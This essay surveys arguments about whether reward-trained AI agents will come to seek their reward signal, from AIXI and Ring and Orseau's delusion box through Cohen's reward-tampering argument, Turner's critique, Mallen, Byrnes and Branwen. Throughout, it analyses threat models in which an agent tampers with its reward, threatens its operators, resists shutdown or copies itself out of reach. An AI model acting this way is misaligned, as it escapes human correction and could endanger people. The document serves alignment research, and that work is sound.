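According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's 2005 book already discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. In 2012 he imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and again listed threats against its teacher among the likely results. But he doubted that it would "take drugs" by hacking its own reward system, since an early death would deprive it of too much future reward. An agent that cares about reward in the distant future also has a reason to make sure that nobody can switch it off.

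### The delusion box

In his remark about drugs, Hutter cites *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau that models the temptation directly. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box is a small program that can change the agent's observations before they arrive. At first it leaves them unaltered, but the agent can rewrite it at any step.

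If the agent's reward is part of what it observes, it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has one and ignores it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most r̄ if the box exists and 1 if it doesn't, which averages P × r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

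P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box is there, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau try the box on three other ideal agents, which differ only in what they maximise. An agent that seeks a goal defined in terms of its observations uses the box to fake them whenever that is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly uses the box to feed itself a predictable stream. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it would learn nothing from fake observations. The problem therefore affects any agent whose aim is defined by signals it can alter, not only agents that seek reward.

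In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the world can also rewrite the agent's code, so the agent has something to lose. In one special case, the only alternative to the agent's present code is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report 0. The agent gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so the best reinforcement learner behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments", not theorems, and the special case is narrow. Still, it shows how an agent that cares only about a number could compete with people over physical things.

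### The argument by definition

AIXI seizes the button because its rule for choosing actions refers to reward. This reason may not apply to every agent that engineers train with reward. The argument that it does is that a reinforcement learner maximises reward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning is a reinforcement learner, so the trained agent will take over the signal if it can. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, comes close to making this argument. It includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶, and its write-up calls using the tile "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

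The claim is correct for the agents in that demonstration. It fails as a general argument because it uses "reinforcement learner" to mean first the learning algorithm and then the trained policy, which need not refer to reward. The definition applies to a planner that chooses actions by their predicted reward, but we would have to examine a trained network to know whether it chooses that way.

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe an agent by the utility function it maximises, which for a reinforcement learner is usually the discounted sum of its rewards. They define misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's utility function and that of its human designer. The model therefore assumes that a reward-trained agent wants reward, and leaves open only how far reward departs from what the designer wants. Everitt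 and Hutter describe an agent that short-circuits its reward as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They argue that ideal agents are worth studying because any intelligent agent has an incentive to become more like one. Their ideal agent is Bayesian, meaning that it assigns probabilities to its theories and updates them on the evidence. This argument supports a conclusion about how a capable agent will reason but not about what it will value, since an agent that cares only about tidy corridors could be a perfect Bayesian. They also warn against reading too much into Bayesian results when thinking about practical agents, because neural networks update imperfectly on new data.

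### The argument by mechanism

A better argument assumes only that the agent is unsure what it is supposed to achieve and uses reward as evidence, not that it wants reward in any special sense. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) contains a short version. An agent may have one theory in which reward comes from satisfying its operators and another in which it comes from whatever number someone enters at a keyboard. A Bayesian agent would gain by experimenting with wireheading to find out which theory is right.

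Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explains the paper in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He first sets aside the usual worry that designers will choose a bad measure, by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

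Reward could equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera sees, which is the proximal model. Both theories fit everything the agent has experienced. To test them, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. Secretly altering a cell in its own memory would not be enough, because people might notice the next day and shut it down.

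Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms theories about where reward comes from at least as well as people do | A narrow task that a fixed habit can handle |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | An agent designed to assume the worst about untried actions |
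| 3. It doesn't find the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one | A chess program, for which "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than any theory about computers on Earth |
| 4. Testing the two models costs it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some way of taking control exists | An agent that can only show text to an operator in a sealed room |
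| 6. It can beat a weaker opponent in any contest it is possible to win | Cohen regards this one as clear |

The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. Cohen thinks a far-sighted agent wouldn't tamper if it had no route to lasting control, because tampering would only get it switched off. If it had such a route and valued nothing but reward, it would use any amount of energy, including energy that people need to grow food, to reduce its chance of losing that reward from one in a million to one in ten million. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival. Cohen doesn't say when such an agent might exist, and he thinks it plausible, though not especially likely, that it will take another 80 years.

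### How much the agent has to doubt

Cohen considers two of the conditions critical. The agent must take the proximal model seriously, and it must have some way to gain enough power. How seriously it must take the model depends on how long it expects to act.

Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step under either model, and a test means giving up ten steps' reward, or 6. If the proximal model is true, the agent can then hold the signal at 1 and gain an extra 0.4 on each remaining step. With 1,000 steps to go, including the test, that gain is 0.4 × 990, or 396, so the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 6/396, about 1.5%. With a million steps to go, the threshold is about 0.0015%. With 20 steps to go, the gain is only 4, so the test isn't worthwhile even if the agent is nearly certain that the proximal model is true.

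These figures make far-sighted agents look dangerous, since almost any doubt justifies a test, but small differences in simplicity also have large effects. Under AIXI's weighting, the proximal model falls below the 1.5% threshold if its program is seven bits longer than the distal one, and below the 0.0015% threshold if it is seventeen bits longer. Ten extra bits would therefore offset a future a thousand times as long. Nobody knows how to measure the corresponding bias in a trained neural network, so the argument alone isn't enough to conclude that a given network would test.

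One of the podcast's hosts suggested creating such a bias on purpose, by putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would remain possible in a slightly longer form, as "the number the camera sees, unless the button that cancels rewards is down". The distal model would stay as short as before, so repeating such moves might eventually make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider. He said he would like people to study whether that could work.

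### Whether a trained policy would have the doubt at all

The assumption that the agent forms theories about the source of its reward is mostly a claim about what the agent wants, though it sounds like a modest claim about intelligence. In the weaker argument, that claim came from the definition. A network that simply cares about tidy corridors has no reason to investigate where its reward comes from. Alex Turner in effect denies the assumption when he objects that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal.

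Cohen's first answer is to avoid the word "reward". Suppose an agent faces a long series of unfamiliar video games and gets 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use its early attempts to find out what raises the score. Any successful policy must therefore treat something it observes as evidence about its goal, and it might be able to interfere with what it observes. Cohen says that describing an agent as "just wanting" to win at chess means the same thing as saying it has an overwhelming bias towards the theory that reward comes from winning.

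His other answer is a question. Could an agent become far better than any person at getting reward "without trying"?

The video-game case is the strongest part of the argument because it shows how training could produce a policy that seeks reward even if nobody designed it to. The case applies to agents that must keep discovering new goals while they act. If the goal stays the same, or if the agent no longer sees reward after training, a policy can do well with fixed aims. Cohen replies that agents without access to reward will be of limited use in some settings. He may be right about the most ambitious uses, such as running a company through conditions that nobody foresaw. But an agent could learn new goals by reading instructions, and it would then treat those instructions as evidence about its goal. It could still tamper with them, though that would be a different danger from wanting reward.

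The hosts also raised human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making most of them care about that above all. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise. This is a fair point about future training methods, but such training would push an agent towards reward itself only if the imagined situations included some in which controlling the signal yielded more reward than doing the task.

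### Yudkowsky and Bengio

Turner has criticised prominent writers for assuming that reinforcement learning, by definition, produces reward maximisers. One of his examples is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Part of the list fits this description. Yudkowsky argues that current methods, as designed, can direct a system only towards simple functions of its sensory data and reward, and that a powerful system optimising such a function would have reason to kill everyone and keep control of its reward button. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start, makes a similar point. If designers reward an agent for putting an apricot on a plate, an advanced agent may find other ways to produce the same image of an apricot.

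However, Yudkowsky writes in another item on the same list that training hard on an exact objective doesn't create an inner version of it that the system will keep pursuing in new situations, and he too uses human evolution as his example. Turner's description is therefore unfair to the list as a whole. The passage about the reward button describes what would happen if current methods worked as designed, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to.

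Turner makes the same complaint about Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and here it has more force. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and three others argue that if developers give an advanced system the objective of maximising its reward and then sometimes withhold reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove people from the process. The argument starts with reward as the system's objective, which is the step Turner disputes. The rest concerns how agents that plan over long periods behave, not how terms are defined, and is close to the second half of Cohen's argument.

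These arguments draw little on the reward hypothesis or "Reward is enough". Most of the work on AIXI is older than the 2021 paper. Ring and Orseau cite six works, none by Sutton, and Everitt and Hutter cite the 1998 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook only for the difference between model-free and model-based agents. Yudkowsky mentions neither claim in his list. None of the arguments depends on every goal being expressible as a reward, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fakes its observations without receiving any reward.

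## The critique that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Cohen's argument applies only to an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should pursue. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that networks trained with reward generally won't do this. He compares reward to a chisel, because each reward changes the network slightly. In his view, the network's aims depend on the combined effect of these changes and need not include reward itself.

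### Turner's two claims

Turner claims that trained agents will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value" their reward signal. An agent values reward intrinsically if it wants reward for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else, such as persuading engineers to deploy the agent. The word "primarily" leaves room for weaker desires. Turner thinks that some people do care about reward for itself, and he expects highly capable agents to want it a little, but less than other things.

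Turner's claim depends on his definition of a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. With people, the task might be eating pizza and the reward the brain signal that eating it triggers. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He thinks pleasure and the brain's learning signal are probably different, so this isn't a clear counterexample, but it shows how hard the test is to apply to people.

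Turner's other claim is that a reward function is better understood as setting how strongly each event changes the policy than as a utility function, which states how good each outcome is. Suppose a designer gives the corridor robot 10 for a can in the bin and 2 for each grab. On Turner's view, these numbers set how strongly each event will change the policy, and they don't mean that a delivery is five times as good as a grab. Designers already think this way when they add small rewards to speed up learning, a practice Turner cites as the main exception to the usual view of reward as utility.

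Slides by de Font Reaulx on reward in natural agents describe a tension in what theorists want from reward. They want it to be a signal that updates the agent and is simple enough to be innate, but they also want it to be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner treats reward only as the update signal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had already separated the objective used in training from the objective a trained network pursues, but Turner goes further, since he doesn't think reward should count as an objective at all.

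The two claims are independent. A signal that does nothing except change a network's weights could still produce a network that wants the signal.

The original essay was about deep reinforcement learning in general, but in September 2023 Turner added a note saying that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

### What a reward does to the weights

REINFORCE changes the policy's parameters θ after each action a, taken in situation s, by

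Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that scales each step, and G is the return that followed the action. The last term is the direction in which moving the parameters makes that action more probable. The return multiplies this term, whose direction depends only on the policy and the action it took.

Suppose a policy chooses between two levers and has a single adjustable number, h, its preference for the left one. The chance that it pulls left is

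P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

At the start h is 0, so the chance of pulling left is 0.5. For a left pull, the last term in the update is 1 − P(left), or 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, h rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance of pulling left rises to about 0.5125. If the reward is 0, neither changes. The table shows other results, each starting from h = 0.

| Lever pulled | Reward | Change in h | New chance of pulling left |
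|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | +0.05 | 0.5125 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left | −1 | −0.05 | 0.4875 |
| Left | 10 | +0.5 | 0.6225 |
| Right | 1 | −0.05 | 0.4875 |

Some researchers describe reward as a multiplier on the learning rate, because a reward of 10 at a learning rate of 0.1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 at a learning rate of 1.

Many versions of the algorithm first subtract a baseline, often the agent's usual reward. With a baseline of 1, a left pull that earns 1 changes nothing, and one that earns 0 lowers h by 0.05. The same reward can therefore encourage an action or leave it alone, depending on the baseline. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Turner's view that reward doesn't measure goodness. Subtracting the same baseline from both levers' rewards leaves the difference between them intact, so reward still ranks the actions, at least in the sense that the policy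 moves on average towards the lever that gives more reward.

The lever example supports Turner's first claim better. This policy takes no input, so it cannot observe reward, and its choices depend only on h. If someone swapped the levers after training, the policy would keep pulling left and get no reward. Reward affected the policy only through the update formula.

A large network could be different because it may contain computations about reward, which the update can also strengthen. In Turner's essay, a person eats pizza after thinking that the shop is nearby and that the evening will be fun. The reward makes such thoughts more likely to guide the person next time. If the person had instead thought about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have gained influence. Turner accepts that this is one way to become a reward optimizer, but he doesn't think it is the usual way,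 since an agent putting rubbish in a bin is probably representing the rubbish and the bin.

He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this to the looser claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction weakens his argument a little, because an update can strengthen connections that played almost no part in the action. An agent that doesn't think about reward early in training could therefore still start to do so later.

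### Three agents with the same reward

Suppose a robot on a beach earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a pebble. Throughout training, a red flag stands beside every pebble, so that reaching one means reaching the other. This training could produce an agent that seeks pebbles, one that seeks red flags, or one that seeks the reward signal and goes to pebbles because they produce it. All three would walk the same paths and earn the same reward, so telling them apart requires changing the beach.

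| New situation | Pebble seeker | Flag seeker | Reward seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pebble without a flag pays 1, and a flag without a pebble pays 0 | Goes to the pebble | Goes to the flag | Goes to the pebble |
| A flagged pebble pays 0, and a button pays 1 | Goes to the pebble | Goes to the flag beside the pebble | Presses the button |

(The reward seeker needs to know what pays in the new situation.)

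Only the button tests whether the agent is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a robot that passes the flag test might still be pursuing reward.

Turner disputes the argument that training must produce reward seekers because it selects for reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object around, it also selects for reaching red objects. Turner's point is correct, but it applies equally to agents that seek reward, the goal, or red objects. It removes one reason to expect a reward seeker without giving a reason to expect another kind of agent.

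Turner argues that we have no more reason to expect a robot trained to put rubbish away in a blue room to want reward than to want blue walls, which nobody predicts. The comparison works if training stays in one room. But if training moves on to green rooms and then outdoors, blue walls stop accompanying success, as do most other coincidental features. Reward accompanies success in every environment because training is set up that way.

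### What could favour one of them

The reward seeker gains an advantage as soon as training rewards anything other than the task. Suppose the beach has 950 pebbles and 50 painted shells that the counter records as pebbles. The pebble seeker earns 950 and the reward seeker earns 1,000. Several of Turner's critics rely on this point. Real reward signals always contain some errors, and an agent that understands its situation well enough to pick whatever will earn reward should earn more than one that just does the task.

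But an agent that seeks pebbles and painted shells would also earn 1,000. Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) calls such a mixture a kludge, a set of motives that each work in some situations and together earn as much as possible. According to Mallen, a motive gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. A kludge can therefore gain as much influence as reward seeking. So can a long-term aim unrelated to the task, if the agent sees that earning reward now will keep it in use and help it pursue that aim later.

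Kludges do badly in unfamiliar situations. An agent may have no suitable habit for a new task but still know what would earn reward there, and training on that task then strengthens its general motive to seek reward. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task with 10 successes on each. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets strengthened 10 times, while a habit of working out what earns reward could be strengthened 1,000 times. Turner had raised the same possibility in 2022, using mazes and sonnets as examples of varied tasks. The general motive has less of an advantage if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because a few specific motives are then enough.

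Mallen lists other influences that don't depend on how much reward an agent earns. A single general motive might take fewer parameters to represent than a hundred special ones. Pressure for speed favours habits over deliberate reward seeking, and reward seeking over long-term scheming, which needs an extra step of reasoning about why reward is useful. But there are vastly more possible long-term aims than ways of aiming at reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's follow-up from January 2026, calls reward seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning, but says the same is true of several similar goals, such as wanting to be the version of a system that ends up with influence. These considerations conflict, and nobody knows how to weigh them for a particular network.

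The choice between pebbles and flags is easier to study. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The colour and shape always appeared together, as the pebble and the flag do. They then put two new objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs.

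The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted the agents most and black attracted them least, although training had rewarded no feature more than another.

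The order of training also mattered. Some of the agents went through a second stage of training with a different goal object, and they kept a preference for features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew, and they learned a much weaker preference for the new feature than they otherwise would have. These results support Turner's general view that an agent's aims depend on its training history and on what its network learns easily. They don't bear directly on the reward seeker, because the agents saw only images of the maze and could not get reward without reaching an object.

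Steven Byrnes argued in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) that the order in which an agent learns things could also work against a desire for reward itself, an effect he calls "finders keepers". Many algorithms learn from the difference between actual and predicted reward, so once something predicts the reward well, there is little left to learn.

Suppose each pebble gives a reward of 1. The agent predicts reward by adding up the values it attaches to whatever it has in mind, then changes each of those values by half the prediction error. If it has only pebbles in mind, their value rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 over four visits. If the agent then learns about the reward signal and also thinks of it at the next pebble, the error is only 0.0625. Both values rise by about 0.031, the prediction becomes exactly 1, and learning stops. The agent values pebbles at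 about 0.97 and the signal at about 0.03. If it had known about the signal and thought of it from the beginning, it would have valued each at 0.5.

Byrnes also notes that credit may go mainly to things that come just before the unexpected reward, in which case the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much credit. But language models have read about reward before they receive any, so finders keepers is less likely to stop them from making reward their goal than it is for a robot that starts from nothing. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed pretrained models, and he later revised his view on this point.

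### The comparison with evolution

Turner's best-known argument is the comparison with evolution that Cohen's interviewers also raised. Selection for passing on genes didn't make people care about that above all else, so selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that aim at it.

Human evolution is a valid counterexample to the general rule that selecting for something produces a desire for it, but it is weaker evidence of how likely an agent is to seek reward. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so selection could hardly have made them want to copy their genes, whereas an advanced agent may well know what its reward is. Some critics also think the gap between human desires and genetic fitness is smaller than Turner suggests, since many people do want fit grandchildren and would presumably want them more after further selection.

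Learning during one person's life is a closer comparison. The brain has its own reward signals, and most people care more about particular friends or dogs than about those signals. Turner takes this to be the normal result of learning from reward. His critics reply that the brain does much more than learn from reward, and that fear of death or love for one's children may not come from reward learning. If so, people aren't a clean example of what reward training produces.

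The comparison with evolution can also support the other side. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people who do. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, uses this to argue that an algorithm that doesn't pursue reward may still train agents that do.

### Exploration and the convergence theorems

Some reinforcement learning theorems do seem to imply that agents end up maximising reward. They give conditions under which an algorithm is guaranteed to reach a policy with the highest possible return. If seizing the reward signal gives the highest return, an algorithm that meets the conditions will produce a policy that seizes it.

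Turner answers with an example about drugs. Value iteration keeps an estimate of the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours. Suppose taking a certain drug gives a reward of 1,000, the drug is 100 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.99. After 100 rounds of updates, the value of setting off for it is 0.99⁹⁹ × 1,000, or about 370. If no other option is worth more, the best policy is to set off at once, even for someone who has never tried the drug.

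People don't have a complete table of the world to learn from. For an agent that learns from its own experience, the usual convergence guarantees require it to keep trying every action in every situation, and an agent that did this would soon try something fatal. Any sensible agent explores selectively, so it may never press the reward button, and if it never does, reward can't reinforce pressing it.

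Turner is right that the theorems don't prove that real agents will seize their reward. But that isn't evidence that they won't, and some routes to reward seeking don't need unusual exploration. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests will meet faulty tests in its ordinary work, and an agent that reads or plans may work out what a reward button does before pressing it. The people who build agents also want high reward, as the title of *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a largely sympathetic response to Turner, points out. If an agent keeps missing an easy source of reward, they are likely to change how it explores, though they would presumably try to keep it away from the button.

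### Why an agent might leave the button alone

Turner also argues that a capable agent would have a reason not to press a button that triggers its reward. Suppose a robot that cares about tidy corridors learns of such a button. It can predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and lead it to do less tidying. Because it currently cares about tidiness, it avoids the button. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. Turner thinks that people avoid addictive drugs for the same reason. An agent early in training might press the button by accident before it could foresee the effects, so he advises keeping the button out of its reach.

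He later gave critics a sharper version, in which an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry seeker, it may never enter the maze. One critic answered that an agent able to predict such a large update must also be able to predict the reward of 100, and that a planner that chooses by predicted reward would go straight for the blueberry.

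Both are right about the agents they have in mind. The agent avoids the maze if it acts on an established love of raspberries and enters if it acts on predicted reward. Turner's argument therefore shows how a far-sighted agent could protect an aim other than reward once it has one, but it can't show that training will produce such an aim.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that the raspberry lover would do the opposite and eat the blueberry so that it could go on loving raspberries. If training keeps or changes a whole policy according to its score, a low score makes changes more likely, so the agent's safest course is to score well. Byrnes has suggested that the agent's behaviour depends on how it learns. Updates at the end of an episode can act on the policy as a whole, much as evolution does, while updates during an agent's life strengthen whatever it has just done, as a drug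 does. This complicates Turner's argument, because the policy-gradient methods in his note often update at the end of an episode. A far-sighted agent trained this way could pursue reward throughout training without valuing it for its own sake.

An agent that does not seek reward can still be dangerous. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop it, remarks that the agent would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the agent's values. Pope's agent would take the button to protect its aims, whereas AIXI would take it for the reward, but the people operating the button would lose control either way.

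### Planners that search for reward

Turner's 2023 note excludes model-based agents, which can compare the predicted rewards of different plans before acting. Branwen thinks excluding them makes the essay nearly irrelevant to the systems that matter, since any highly capable agent will plan.

Branwen's main example is AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations of a game before it moves. A network estimates the chance of winning from positions that the search doesn't follow to the end. Suppose the network gives capturing a piece a 70% chance of winning and a quiet move 60%, but the capture loses by force in six moves. A search three moves deep picks the capture, but one deep enough to find the loss gives the capture its true value of −1 and picks the quiet move. With more search, the network's mistakes matter less, and Branwen describes the network as just a way of storing the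 results of search. Such programs will readily give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

Turner agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from explicit search on reward, as AIXI's does. He denies that AlphaZero is such a system, because much of its strength comes from its network's learned judgement, which might track something that correlated with winning in the past.

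Branwen has the better argument about what AlphaZero pursues on the board, since longer searches correct the network toward real wins. But winning is also the task, and AlphaZero's model of chess contains no scoreboard that a player could alter. Turner's test can't be applied because there is no way to offer AlphaZero reward without a win. Its successor, MuZero, is a better case because it learns to predict rewards from experience instead of being given the rules. If a fault in a game gave reward during training, MuZero could learn to predict that reward and plan to get it, though it would still be choosing by its own prediction of the reward.

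Branwen also argues that Turner's claim fails for some agents trained by model-free methods. In a variant of the two-lever example, the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The network sees its past pulls and rewards, and the levers often swap places during training. The best strategy it can learn is to use that history to detect swaps.

If there is a 1% chance that someone swapped the levers overnight, the odds of a swap start at 1 to 99. Each failure on the left is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so it multiplies the odds by 4. After three failures the odds are 64 to 99, and the network should keep pulling left. After four they are 256 to 99, a probability of 72%, and it should switch to the right. The network does this with its weights frozen, so the switch comes from the policy rather than the learning algorithm, which means REINFORCE has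 produced a policy that itself learns from reward.

A network that uses reward as evidence about which lever is better is an exception to any claim that model-free training can't produce agents that respond to reward. It isn't yet a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because with levers there is no further task that could diverge from reward. Cohen's series of unfamiliar video games comes closer, because the games have only the score in common, and a network trained on them would have little reason to ignore a button that raised the score directly.

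### Values that part from reward

Like Branwen, Byrnes expects powerful AI to plan, but he doesn't think that planning makes an agent a reward maximiser. The planners he described in 2021 can't use the real reward function to evaluate events they only imagine. They learn an event's reward only when it happens, and from that experience they build up a value function, which they use to compare plans. Byrnes pictures the learning process as a little demon that edits the agent's desires to match the reward, using crude rules and without understanding what the desires mean.

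*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a response to Silver and Sutton, explains when an agent's desires will differ from its reward. Training pulls the value function towards the reward, but only for the kinds of situation the agent has met, and an agent that invents new plans keeps moving into new ones. If an ordinary plan turns out badly, the reward corrects the value function for next time. If the plan was to edit the reward function, or to copy the agent somewhere its makers can't reach, the correction comes too late.

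His example is a highly addictive drug. Taking it would strongly activate the brain's reward system, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Their learned values determine their choice. Some people go further and change their own reward. A person with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, and a person who drinks too much may take disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant.

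The example has a weakness, because refusing the drug might also maximize long-run reward. Suppose an ordinary life brings a reward of 3 a day, while the drug brings 10 a day for a month and then −2 a day for years. The drug user is 210 ahead after 30 days but then loses 5 a day relative to the abstainer, who is ahead from day 73. A good enough planner who wanted only reward would also refuse the drug.

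A harmless drug with an endless supply would be a cleaner test, and the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine comes close. The machine would give a person a simulated life of the best possible experiences, and most people say they would not get in. Defenders of the view that clever agents seek reward attribute this to poor prediction. They argue that people picture their grieving families so vividly that the thought outweighs decades of bliss, and that someone who added up the rewards properly would accept. This may be true of a few committed hedonists, but many thoughtful people understand the offer and still refuse it.

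Byrnes's point about mechanism holds either way. Someone who refuses a drug they have never taken is acting on a learned prediction, since the drug has given them no reward. How closely such predictions match the real reward depends on the agent's experience and how it learns, and Byrnes gives no general reason to expect a perfect match.

He doesn't find this reassuring, because from a programmer's point of view, an agent that edits its reward to suit its present values has stopped accepting corrections. He also doesn't rule out that an agent could want reward. In 2021 he distinguished between a weak drive, which is wanting more reward if other things are equal, and a strong drive, which is wanting nothing else. He thought that almost all people have the weak drive and almost none have the strong one, and that AI systems would probably be similar. He still advised against controlling a robot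 with a reward button that it could reach, because the robot might try to take the button.

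## Whether the two hypotheses describe a problem or a motive

Turner, Byrnes and their critics disagree about what a trained agent wants, but Sutton, Silver and their co-authors may not have been making a claim about that. Their hypotheses could describe a problem that a designer sets and an agent solves somehow, or a motive that the agent acts on. The argument that trained agents will seize their reward depends on the hypotheses describing a motive.

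Sutton's reward hypothesis is the easier of the two to classify. It starts from a goal and holds that some reward expresses it. If someone wants a bell to ring, a reward of 1 for the first ring expresses that goal, though the person may never have heard of the number. The prediction that agents will want reward goes in the opposite direction, from a number that a machine sends during training to a goal. The reward hypothesis doesn't support that step, whether the goal in question is the designer's or the agent's.

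Sutton has sometimes worded the hypothesis in a way that hides the difference. In the AIhub interview with Stephen Hanson, he spoke of maximising "a single scalar signal that we receive from the world". An agent could block or fake such a signal, but not a number that only measures how well it is achieving its goal.

### The wording of the 2021 paper

"Reward is enough" states several times that it concerns the problem. Silver and colleagues write that the paper "does not delve into the nature of the agent", and that they are interested in the intelligence that "any solution" to the problem may induce. Later they call their main hypothesis "agnostic" about the nature of the agent. They count an agent as good if it performs well at maximising cumulative reward, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. This definition concerns only performance, so agents with quite different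 motives could meet it.

The hypothesis holds that intelligence "can be understood as" serving the maximisation of reward, and Silver and colleagues describe the squirrel's behaviour in similar words. This wording fits the view of goals that Sutton took from Dennett. An observer can find it useful to treat a squirrel as maximising satiation without supposing that the squirrel has any idea of satiation.

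Silver and colleagues describe a learning agent as having an internal process that finds "a behaviour that maximises future reward". A footnote adds that the agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal if someone chose it to serve that goal. Suppose an inspector marks a robot's kitchen once a week. The designer might give the robot an internal reward for every clean plate, or for looking into cupboards it hasn't opened before. The robot would then learn from that reward, while the designer judged it by the inspector's marks. Silver and colleagues describe people in the same way, with reproductive success as the measure and the brain's own reward as the signal.

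So the paper does separate the measure of success from the signal the learner learns from. But both are rewards, so it does not go as far as Turner's distinction. Turner would add the learned policy's aim, which may match neither the inspector's marks nor the points for plates.

Other phrases can be read as describing a motive. Silver and colleagues write that all of an animal's abilities serve "a singular goal" of maximising its reward, that abilities arise from the "pursuit" of rewards, and that general intelligence could come from agents that "learn to maximise future reward". They describe the kitchen robot's goal as "to maximise a reward signal measuring cleanliness", but their next sentence is about what the robot needs in order to maximise cleanliness, so the goal has changed from the signal to what it measures. This change is harmless if the robot can only raise the signal by cleaning,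 but if it can alter the signal in other ways, the two goals are different.

The phrase "singular goal" is weak evidence about motives. It contrasts with the older practice of giving perception, language and social skill separate objectives, so it concerns how many objectives a designer needs. Silver and colleagues also define reward as a measurement of "progress towards a goal", which makes reward distinct from the goal itself.

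"Learn to maximise future reward" is harder to set aside, because it is part of the conjecture about learning agents in "Reward is enough", and that conjecture can't be wholly agnostic about the agent. The phrase most likely means that the agent's behaviour comes to earn more reward. But under the conjecture, that behaviour should also keep earning reward as the world changes, and an agent that pursues reward would be one natural way to achieve this.

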